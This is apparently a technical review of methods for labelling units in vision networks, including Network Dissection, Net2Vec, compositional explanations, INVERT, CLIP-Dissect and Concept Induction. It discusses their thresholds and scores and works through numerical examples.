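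The minimum IoU of 0.04 is lenient. If a filter's masks and the concept's regions have the same total area, they can reach the minimum by sharing less than 8% of that area, so more than 92% of the mask area can lie on other things. A filter whose masks always lie inside the concept's regions gets the same score if those regions cover 25 times as many pixels, even though it picks out only a small part of what its label names. Bau and colleagues report that changing the minimum leaves the ranking of networks stable, which supports using the method to compare networks but is no evidence that a label near the minimum fits its filter.

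The two cut-offs also interact. A mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU with a colour that covers a share $q$ of them can't exceed roughly $0.005/q$. For any colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, this limit is below the 0.04 cut-off, so even a perfect detector would go unlabelled.

The threshold is a percentile of the filter's own activations, so rescaling the filter doesn't change its mask. The mask has a bit for each position, not one for the whole image. A rule that uses "lamp" as a condition therefore still needs a way to reduce the activation map to a single number and a threshold for that number, and the label may not fit the images that the new threshold selects. POEM, a later rule-extraction method, takes its filter labels from Network Dissection.

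### How well the labels fit

Bau and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers 15 pictures per filter, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They counted only filters for which people had already agreed on a description. In the scene-trained AlexNet, workers accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the last convolutional layer. They accepted 82% and 91% of the phrases written by people for the same layers. The last layer had 194 such filters, so about 138 of its 256 filters, or 54%, had an automatic label that people accepted.

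*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the project, splits these figures by type of concept. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 86% of the labels for scenes, 75% for objects and only 39% for textures. Some disagreements come from the overlap measure itself. People described one filter in the fourth layer as detecting horizontal lines, but its automatic label was "crosswalk". A crosswalk's painted stripes are horizontal lines, so overlap alone can't determine which description is right. The overlap measure also can't find a concept that Broden lacks.

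The number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, varies with the architecture and the training. Deeper networks generally had more. Training on scenes produced more than training on ImageNet objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one might expect, since it never received coloured input. Batch normalisation considerably reduced the number of unique detectors while slightly improving accuracy.

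Further training can also make a filter's label wrong. When the researchers further trained an ImageNet network on scenes, only 139 of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One filter's concept changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Older rule-extraction methods that relied on units keeping their meanings during training would have failed badly here.

### Are single filters special?

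Before Network Dissection, there was evidence that looking at single filters was a mistake. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the pictures that most activated a single unit with those that scored highest on a random weighted sum of all the units in the layer, using handwritten digits and ImageNet. Judging by eye, the researchers found that the top pictures resembled one another whether they were selected by a single unit or by a random sum. For instance, the top digits for one random sum had a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that a layer's meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that its individual units have no privileged role.

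Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They replaced its 256 feature maps with 256 weighted sums of all of them, using a random rotation matrix $Q$. Because a rotation is reversible, no information disappears. If the original network computes $g(f(x))$, where $f$ produces the feature maps and $g$ is the rest of the network, then

$$g'(r)=g(Q^{\top}r)\quad\text{with}\quad r=Qf(x)$$

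gives exactly the same answers from the rotated maps.

An example with two filters shows how a rotation can change their labels. Suppose filter $a$ has an activation of 6 on lamps and 0 on beds, and filter $b$ has 0 on lamps and 6 on beds. Rotating by 45 degrees gives the new maps $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. The first is about 4.2 on both lamps and beds, so it no longer distinguishes them. The second is about 4.2 on beds and −4.2 on lamps, so its highest values still pick out beds. The rotation leaves one clean detector instead of two, although a later layer could recover $a$ and $b$ exactly.

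The full rotation of all 256 filters reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. In the longer paper, the researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. They also tested whether a network could learn from rotated maps. They took a scene network with 50.3% accuracy, froze its convolutional layers and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy after retraining was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without it.

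Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues reached opposite conclusions partly because they applied different tests. With thousands of pictures to choose from, a few will usually look alike even for an arbitrary direction. Network Dissection counts every region above the threshold across the dataset, including those that don't fit the concept. The longer paper describes a random combination whose top pictures consistently show heads but whose IoU with "head" is low. On this point Bau and colleagues have the better evidence, because they measured what Szegedy and colleagues had judged from a few rows of pictures.

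The rotation test shows that, in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the filters match Broden's concepts much better than random directions do. A carefully chosen combination of filters might still match a concept better than any single filter does. The test also does not show whether the network uses lamps to recognise bedrooms. A fifth of the unique detectors remained after rotation, so one good match in a layer is weak evidence that the layer's axes are special.

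### Removing filters

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off labelled filters to find out what they contribute. They used VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 kinds of scene. They also changed the labelling so that masks covered the top 1% of positions and a separate network, instead of human annotators, outlined the concepts. That separate network is far from perfect, with an average IoU of 23.4% on objects. The 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

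Filter 150 matched aeroplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. The researchers reduced its activations to one bit per picture, which was on if the maximum exceeded 23.4, and used this bit to separate ImageNet's aeroplanes from its other objects. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 85.6%. This is fairly good for a single bit, since the network had never trained on ImageNet and had no label for aeroplanes.

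The researchers removed a filter by setting its output to zero, without retraining or changing anything else. For each class, they measured how accurately the network distinguished it from all the others, with a chance level of 50%. For "ski resort", the four filters whose individual removal reduced accuracy the most were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

| Filters removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
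|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important filters reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, whereas removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the filters on training pictures and measured the effect on separate pictures, so selecting filters on the test set doesn't explain the result.

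These figures help explain why filters that are easy to interpret can seem unimportant. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) describe a 2018 finding by Morcos and colleagues that units which respond selectively to one class contribute little to performance on new data, and report similar results from their own experiments. But accuracy over all classes can hide a large effect on one of them. Without the 20 filters for ski resorts, the network can barely recognise a ski resort, yet overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points. A filter that matches a concept also need not be selective for one class, since a snow filter may be useful for several. In the 2020 data, filters that were important to many classes had higher IoU scores than filters important to one class or none.

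This is encouraging for rule extraction because a rule for one class might need only a few literals. But the 20 filters that preserved accuracy on ski resorts kept their real values, and Bau and colleagues didn't try replacing those with bits. They also chose the filters by how much removing them reduced accuracy. The snow filter overlaps with snow, but it might matter to the class because of something else it responds to, such as bright, smooth surfaces.

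A second experiment in the same paper used a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of churches. The researchers ranked the 512 filters of one layer by IoU with trees and removed the top 20. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed, and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Here the labels correctly predicted the effect of removing filters, which is stronger evidence than overlap. Nearly half the tree area remained, however, so other filters must also help to draw trees.

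### Net2Vec: a combination for each concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared the best single filter for each concept with the best combination of filters they could learn. They point out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts in complex scenes, so the network must use combinations for at least some concepts. They used the Broden dataset and mainly studied AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

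In their first task, segmentation, they outlined a concept in a picture. They thresholded every filter at its top 0.5%, as in Network Dissection, and learned one weight $w_k$ per filter for each of 682 concepts. The predicted region is where

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)>\tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the filter's feature map, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since $\sigma(z)$ exceeds one half exactly when $z$ is positive, this is a weighted vote between bits. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 1.2 for a filter that responds to ears, 0.8 for fur and −1.5 for grass. A position where the ear and fur filters are on scores 2.0 and counts as dog. A position where the fur and grass filters are on scores −0.7 and doesn't.

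The second task was classification, in which Fong and Vedaldi predicted whether a concept appears anywhere in the picture. Here they took the mean of each feature map, without a threshold, and learned weights and a bias for 1,189 concepts. For both tasks they tested the combinations and single filters on pictures they had not used for learning or selection. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination was at least as good as the best single filter:

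| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training pictures, for which the weights overfitted. In the last convolutional layer, combinations performed two to four times as well as single filters in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks such as predicting a video's sound. Self-supervised networks therefore seem to spread Broden's concepts over more filters.

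A subset of the layer's filters is enough for some concepts. Segmentation was best with 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving at around 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later adopted the figure for objects in one of its baselines, a 16-filter version of Net2Vec.

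The segmentation task uses the same bits for single filters and combinations, so the gain there comes entirely from using more bits per position. Binarising filters therefore does less harm to a concept when the analyst has many filters to work with. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a combination has one weight for every filter in the layer (256 in the last one). Fong and Vedaldi fitted all of these weights to labelled pictures, so a combination's success shows that information about dogs is available in the layer, but the network may never combine the filters that way. Second, they fitted and scored each segmentation only on pictures that contain the concept. In the lamp example, this would remove the third picture and raise the IoU from 0.20 to 0.21. A dog combination that also marks cats is not penalised for doing so on pictures without dogs, so its weights may describe something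 broader than a dog. The concept with the most similar weights is "cat".

The weights also depend on the task, so "dog" has no single direction even when the network and vocabulary are fixed. When Fong and Vedaldi compared concepts by the angle between their weight vectors, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were cat and horse for segmentation, but muzzle and paw for classification. A muzzle is good evidence that a picture contains a dog, although it covers only a small part of the animal.

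Fong and Vedaldi found that even the best single filter for dogs has an IoU of exactly zero on many pictures of dogs, often because none of its activations reaches the on/off threshold. An IoU computed over the whole dataset hides these failures, since a large overlap in some pictures makes up for none in others. Keeping only the top 0.5% of activations also discards nearly everything a filter does, and later researchers labelled the weaker activations as well.

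### Many filters per concept, many concepts per filter

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each filter was the best filter for. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15% of filters were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification. In most layers, many filters were not the best for any concept. Some sharing is inevitable in the first layer, because its 64 filters must cover 682 concepts, an average of more than ten each. But several filters in deeper layers were best for just as many concepts. Filter 66 in the last convolutional layer, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

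A concept therefore typically draws on several filters, each of which typically contributes to several concepts. A polysemantic filter responds to things that have no common description. Filter 66 isn't necessarily polysemantic, because "torso of a farm animal" covers everything on its list. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives an early example of a polysemantic unit in AlexNet's fully connected layers, whose preferred image is a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit that responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots. Both are orange or brown, so they might share a feature that English has no word for.

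*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible causes. The network may represent concepts along directions that don't coincide with its filters, as in the rotation example, or it may represent more concepts than the layer has filters, which researchers call superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that under superposition the directions can't all be at right angles, so concepts interfere with one another and the network needs nonlinear functions to suppress the interference. The difference matters for labelling because a suitable rotation would give every concept its own axis in the first case, but no rotation can do so under superposition, since there are too few axes.

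Sparse autoencoders are a response to superposition. They learn a dictionary of features that can be much larger than the layer, and describe each activation vector with only a few of them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, applied them to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and exchange information between the patches through a mechanism called attention. For an activation vector $x$ at one patch, their autoencoder computes

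$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

The first matrix gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the second matrix rebuilds the vector from the scores that remain. Training adjusts both matrices and $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Kim and colleagues accepted only dictionaries that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained.

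In each layer, the researchers mixed dictionary features with the network's own units and rated 640 of them as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not, without knowing which were which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same kind of rating, and both groups found the features more interpretable than the units in every layer. The researchers then annotated 6,600 features by hand across three transformers. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to describe, and included the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point of a perspective. Unlike an annotator, who can invent such descriptions, Network Dissection can only choose from a fixed list.

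Features were also better than units at accounting for the network's predictions. Kim and colleagues selected small sets of features or units and measured how much of the network's score for a class each set preserved. Averaged over sets of different sizes, features preserved 94.1% in a standard vision transformer and units 61.4%. They also repeated Bau's removal experiment with dictionary features. In ImageNet, pictures of freight cars often contain graffiti, and the network had learned to associate graffiti with freight cars. They took seven classes with similar problems, found the misleading feature in each by examining a single picture, and removed it. The network became better at telling real members of the class from pictures with only the misleading feature (0.904, up from 0.854, where 1 is perfect), and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

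Kim and colleagues also write that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. They don't measure this, but cite three earlier works, including one on language transformers and one on small artificial networks. The claim may well be true, but their ratings cover only transformers, so they can't be used to test it. A fair comparison would need the same raters, pictures and display for both kinds of network.

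Most features in a dictionary are exactly zero for any given patch, so the analyst can define "off" as zero instead of picking a percentile. The features that are on still differ in strength, and the network's later layers respond to those strengths. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats filters, learned combinations of them and dictionary features as units that each output one number and need an explanation, so the same questions about thresholds and labels apply to all three.

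## Labelling the whole range of a filter's activations

Network Dissection labelled filter 106 of a scene-recognition network "bullring". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed labels longer than one word and found that the filter responds to many kinds of sports ground. Both methods' labels describe only the top 0.5% of a filter's activations, but the next layer receives all of them. Later researchers have therefore labelled several ranges of activation separately, or used scores that need no cut-off.

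### Formulas instead of single words

Mu and Andreas join Broden's concepts into logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. A formula marks a region in each picture, just as a single concept does, so its IoU with the filter's mask is computed as before. One filter received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The invented areas below, in pixels, show how such a formula can score higher than a single concept. The filter's mask covers 1,000 pixels, and water and river never overlap.

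| Formula | Area | Shared with mask | Together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 0.11 |
| water OR river | 5,750 | 750 | 6,000 | 0.125 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 2,500 | 700 | 2,800 | 0.25 |

Adding "river" covers more of the mask but also includes a lot of river where the filter is off. Excluding blue removes 3,250 pixels but only 50 from the mask, so the IoU doubles.

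Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which can form about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, too many to score one by one. They therefore used beam search, which keeps the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen length. The search can miss the best formula if the first part of that formula scores poorly alone.

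The method was applied to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network trained on scenes. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single words and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a gain of 68%. For filter 106, IoU rose from 0.05 with "bullring" to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields and excludes football fields. Some gain is automatic, because the search can still return a short formula if a longer one fits no better, and even a filter with no clear meaning will overlap slightly better with a ten-concept formula than with one word.

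Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 random filters. They judged that 69% of the filters had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. In 28 of the meaningful filters, the concepts in the formula looked unrelated. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, describes a filter for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A rule extractor that printed this formula would confuse readers even though the filter is coherent.

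The researchers also used the formulas to find ways to change the network's predictions. The filter for non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water in one picture blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, faults Mu and Andreas for not validating their explanations. The edited pictures partly test the explanations, but the researchers made them by hand for a few selected filters and warn against treating a formula as causal proof. They left open whether a simple classifier over on/off concept detectors could replace the deep network.

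### One formula for each range

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to all of a filter's non-zero activations. They first lowered the usual threshold step by step and found that the labels included more colours and fewer objects. A lower threshold produces larger masks, which favour larger concepts, but colours and objects cover similar areas on average, so they concluded that filters respond to different concepts at different activation strengths.

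Their method divides a filter's activations into five groups using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each value to the group with the nearest average, then recomputes the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. With three groups, the values 1, 2, 2, 9, 10 and 24 would split into 1–2, 9–10 and 24. Each group's lowest and highest values define a range. For each range, the method makes a mask of the pixels whose activations fall inside it and searches for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with that mask. A pixel at 24 is off in the mask for 9–10, whereas a threshold low enough to turn on the 9 would also turn on the 24. Multiplying the filter's activations by ten multiplies the ranges by ten and leaves the masks unchanged.

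The original beam search took more than 60 minutes per run, so five runs per filter would have taken hours. La Rosa and colleagues cut each run to under two minutes by estimating an upper limit on each candidate formula's IoU from the sizes and outer boundaries of its regions, then computing the exact IoU only for promising candidates. On average, the search computed exact scores for 129 formulas instead of 39,656.

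The table shows their main results for the scene-trained ResNet-18, using pictures and outlines from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden. Activation coverage is the share of the filter's mask that lies inside the formula's regions, and detection accuracy is the share of those regions that lies inside the mask. In the water example, coverage is 70% and accuracy is 28%. The last column gives the share of 128 filters whose formula was a "default", explained below.

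| Activations labelled | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Default formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, one word | 0.05 | 14% | 15% | – |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | – |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

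The weakest activations have by far the best scores but the least informative formulas. Most of these formulas are unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across filters. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got this kind of formula in every range. They concluded that the search defaults to such formulas when activations are effectively random, and called the ranges where this happens unspecialised. A default formula therefore isn't evidence of a learned concept, whatever its IoU, though the filter may still be responding to a concept that is missing from the dataset.

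Chance overlap explains how a meaningless formula can score so well. If a mask covers a share $p$ of all pixels and a formula covers a share $q$, and the two are unrelated, their expected IoU is roughly

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

With $p=q=0.4$ this gives 0.25, close to the average for range 1, and with $p=q=0.01$ it gives 0.005. An IoU of 0.09 in the highest range can therefore be much better evidence than 0.27 in the lowest. The researchers also average the five ranges, which makes the method look better than it is. Their appendix lists Harth's 2022 modified IoU, which subtracts the overlap expected by chance, but they optimised the ordinary IoU.

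Whether a range gets default formulas seems to depend more on its closeness to zero than on its being the lowest. DenseNet-161, a deeper network, has negative as well as positive activations in the layer studied because no ReLU precedes it. Its values near zero fall in range 3, where 95% of the formulas were defaults, compared with 5% in each of the lowest and highest ranges. Strongly negative activations can therefore have their own label, which a method that uses only the highest activations would miss.

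Above the default ranges, the formulas often become more specific as activations rise, which the researchers call progressive specialisation. Filter 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Weaker activations also often cover the surroundings of an object that stronger ones mark. Other filters respond to unrelated things in different ranges, such as filter 368, whose formulas include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. If a rule's threshold counted several of these ranges as "on", a single label for "on" would be wrong much of the time.

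The researchers judged that about 85% of 128 filters had unrelated concepts somewhere across their five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the highest activations. The researchers call their judgements subjective. The 85% may also include filters that look inconsistent only because a default formula appears alongside a real one.

Weaker activations also affect the network's predictions. When the researchers masked the activations in one range at a time, the network changed its answer for 9.7% of pictures with range 1, where almost no filter has a meaningful formula, and for between 11.6% and 13.8% with each of the other ranges. Masking the top 0.5% of activations changed the answer for 12.9%. These figures can't be used to rank the ranges by importance, because the ranges probably contain very different numbers of activations and the researchers didn't compare the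 results with masking randomly chosen ones. But the figures are evidence against treating everything below a high threshold as noise.

Results were similar for AlexNet, for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and with a different set of annotated pictures (Pascal). The right number of ranges is less clear. The researchers chose five partly because fewer than 30% of the labels were new with ten or fifteen.

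### Exact searches and open vocabularies

Beam search may miss the best formula, so a poor label could result from the search rather than the filter. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) presented an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. It calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and drops the partial formula if another formula is certain to score higher. Suppose the mask covers 1,000 pixels and "water" shares 300 of them. Adding concepts with AND can only remove pixels, so the IoU of such a formula can't exceed 300/1,000, or 0.3. If another formula is certain to reach 0.35, the algorithm can skip every formula that extends "water" with AND.

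On the Broden annotations, beam search and the exact algorithm returned different formulas for 9% of filters in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Where the formulas differed, the exact algorithm raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. In 27% of the DenseNet cases, the two formulas had the same score and differed only in how they connected the concepts. A better search therefore won't fix the low scores of compositional labels. The exact algorithm took about 96 minutes per filter, compared with about two for a guided beam search.

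Differences in wording can still change what a reader concludes about a filter. Beam search labelled one filter "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing supports that claim. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, and the dataset does have pictures of flowers in dining rooms.

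All these methods need pictures in which people have outlined every concept, a restriction that *CoSy* (2024) also notes. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. For the highest range of the scene-trained ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones, but only 56% of the labels were the same. Some differences are trivial ("CD player" and "video player"), while others come from segmentation errors, such as vertical tanks labelled as arcade machines. A higher IoU with the model's outlines is not by itself evidence of a better label.

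The case for an open vocabulary is stronger when no suitable annotations exist. The researchers studied 2,048 filters of a network that identifies bird species. When they labelled the filters using the human outlines in ADE20K, which shows mostly indoor and outdoor scenes, one filter received the label "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. The filter may well respond to pool tables, but this doesn't explain how it helps the network recognise a bird. A hundred participants rated the relevance of the labels' concepts to the task from 1 to 5. The ADE20K labels averaged 1.51 and the open-vocabulary labels 4.30. The open-vocabulary labels came from bird pictures and a word list tailored to birds, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of a suitable dataset and vocabulary.

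### Class averages

The simplest way to avoid a cut-off on activations is to average them. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, Nguyen, Weller and colleagues (2021) scale the activations in each layer to lie between 0 and 1, take the mean of each feature map, and average these means over all images in a class. They then tag the filters with the highest averages in each layer with the class name, choosing either a fixed number $k$ or a fixed share $q$ of filters. This still involves a cut-off, but it applies to the ranking of filters.

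In VGG-16, one filter received the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", which suggest that it responds to black and yellow patterns. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 100 filters by hand and found common visual or semantic themes in the tags of 88%. They also tested the tags on new pictures. When they attached each class's tag to 25% of the filters, the correct class was among the 50 most frequent tags of a picture's active filters about 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. But at that setting each filter has 250 tags on average, and they acknowledge that so many tags make a filter harder to interpret.

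The method favours filters with large activations, but a filter's scale is nearly arbitrary. Suppose filter A averages 0.30 on cannons and 0.20 on snakes, and filter B averages 0.10 and 0.15. With $k=1$, filter A gets both tags, even though B responds more to snakes than to cannons. Multiplying filter B's activations by four and dividing the next layer's weights for B by four would give B both tags without changing any prediction. Scaling a whole layer doesn't help, because it leaves the filters' relative sizes unchanged. Dividing each filter's averages by its own overall mean would remove the dependence on scale.

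Averages also hide the difference between a filter that responds weakly to every picture in a class and one that responds strongly to a few. The only available tags are class names, so no filter can be tagged "ear" or "wing". The tags may help identify which classes share a filter, but they don't describe what those classes have in common.

### Ranks

INVERT, the method Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, keeps only the order of the activations. It usually takes the mean of each feature map as the map summary, and the only labels it needs are whether each picture contains a concept. Its score is the area under the curve (AUC), the share of pairs in which a picture with the concept has a higher summary than one without it. If three pictures of trucks have summaries of 5, 3 and 2, and four other pictures have 4, 1, 1 and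 0, then the truck picture has the higher summary in 10 of the 12 pairs and the AUC is 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. INVERT uses beam search to look for the formula with the highest AUC.

Rescaling a filter's activations, or changing them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't affect this score. The score therefore doesn't measure how strongly the filter responds. Replacing the 5 in the example with 500 would leave the AUC at 0.83, although the filter's influence on the next layer would be far greater.

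Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output units of classifiers, where the correct labels are known because each unit is meant to detect a particular class. On three ImageNet networks, INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of units, and Network Dissection for about 19%. This test puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it was designed for feature maps, not single class scores. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, the methods were nearly equal (98.8% against 95.1% on one, and 95.2% for both on the other). Filters inside a network are harder to label than output units because training never assigned them a class.

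AUC tends to select narrow concepts. One ResNet-18 unit had an AUC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the pictures. When Bykov and colleagues required a formula to cover at least 1%, they got a broader one about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. Neither is the single correct label, so the analyst also has to choose the minimum coverage.

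A high AUC for a rare concept can also mislead someone who wants to use the filter as a literal in a rule. Suppose the concept appears in 0.3% of the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, or 150 pictures, and a threshold turns the filter on for 90% of these and only 5% of the rest. The filter is then on for 135 pictures that fit the label and about 2,490 that don't, so the label is right for roughly one in twenty of the pictures that turn it on.

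INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of a rank difference at least as large as the one observed if the unit's activations were unrelated to the concept. Network Dissection has no such safeguard. But with 1,473 ImageNet classes and broader categories to choose from, about 74 would pass at the usual 5% level even for a unit that responded at random, so the best label needs to meet a much stricter standard.

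### Similarity to words, and weighted sums

Labelling whole pictures takes less work than outlining parts of them, but people still have to do it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces these human labels with similarities computed by CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP maps pictures and text to vectors, and the similarity between two vectors indicates how well a text fits a picture. A word is a good label for a filter if its similarity to a picture is high when the filter's activation is high and low when the activation is low.

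The method works with any list of words and doesn't require annotated pictures, but it can't show where in a picture the filter responds. If snow and skis nearly always occur together, their similarities will also rise and fall together, and the choice between the two words may depend on details of CLIP's training. Bykov and colleagues object that using a second network adds another model that nobody can fully explain.

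In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), the same two researchers describe a filter by several concepts with weights, and predict its real-valued activation. In general form,

$$\hat a(x)=\sum_c w_c\,s_c(x),$$

where $s_c(x)$ measures how strongly concept $c$ is present in picture $x$. Suppose a filter's summary is 0 for a picture with neither a truck nor anything red, 2 for something red, 4 for a truck and 6 for a red truck. Weights of 4 for "truck" and 2 for "red" predict all four values exactly. A threshold of 3 would record the last two pictures as identical.

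A weighted sum can't express every formula, though. If the filter's summary is 6 for red trucks and 0 for the other three pictures, "red AND truck" describes it perfectly. The best weighted sum, even with a constant added, predicts 4.5 for the red truck and 1.5 for something that is only red or only a truck, which would make the filter seem to respond to red things in general.

To test these explanations, the researchers have a second model predict a filter's activations from the explanation alone, then correlate the predictions with the real activations. Linear explanations reached an average correlation of about 0.4 across many networks, roughly twice that of earlier methods. For a VGG-16 trained on small photographs in 100 classes, the correlation was 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.43 for linear explanations based on labelled concepts, and 0.50 for those based on SigLIP, another image-text model.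 This is the most direct test in this group of whether a label accounts for the whole range of activations, and a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16% of the variance.

*LINE* (2026) applies the same test to INVERT and CLIP-Dissect and, like the 2024 paper, uses SigLIP to make the predictions. This favours explanations that also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP matches "ski" to any image of a snowy slope, it may label a snow filter "ski" and then correctly predict the filter's activations from that word.

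## Testing labels against new images: Concept Induction

A label that fits one set of images may not fit another, so Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University treats each label as a hypothesis. The researchers search the web for new images that match the label and check whether these activate the unit. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version of the method. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared it with two other ways of finding labels.

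### From activations to a logical expression

Concept Induction comes from work on ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of classes and the relations between them. Given an ontology, positive examples and negative examples, a program looks for an expression that is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. The expressions are in description logic, a family of logics for reasoning about classes. For example, "footboard ⊓ chain" describes pictures that contain both a footboard and a chain.

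Dalal and colleagues trained ResNet50V2, a 50-layer residual network, to sort ADE20K pictures into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper. It classified 86% of the validation pictures correctly. They then labelled each unit as follows:

1. Run the network on 1,370 other pictures and find the unit's highest activation.
2. Put pictures that reach at least 80% of this maximum in the positive set and pictures at or below 20% in the negative set. Leave out the rest.
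3. Look up the objects that people had annotated in each picture, and match their names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
4. Search for expressions with ECII, a fast program for Concept Induction, and keep the one with the highest coverage. For an expression $E$, with positive set $P$ and negative set $N$,

$$\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{\#\{\text{pictures in }P\text{ that fit }E\}+\#\{\text{pictures in }N\text{ that don't}\}}{\#(P\cup N)}.$$

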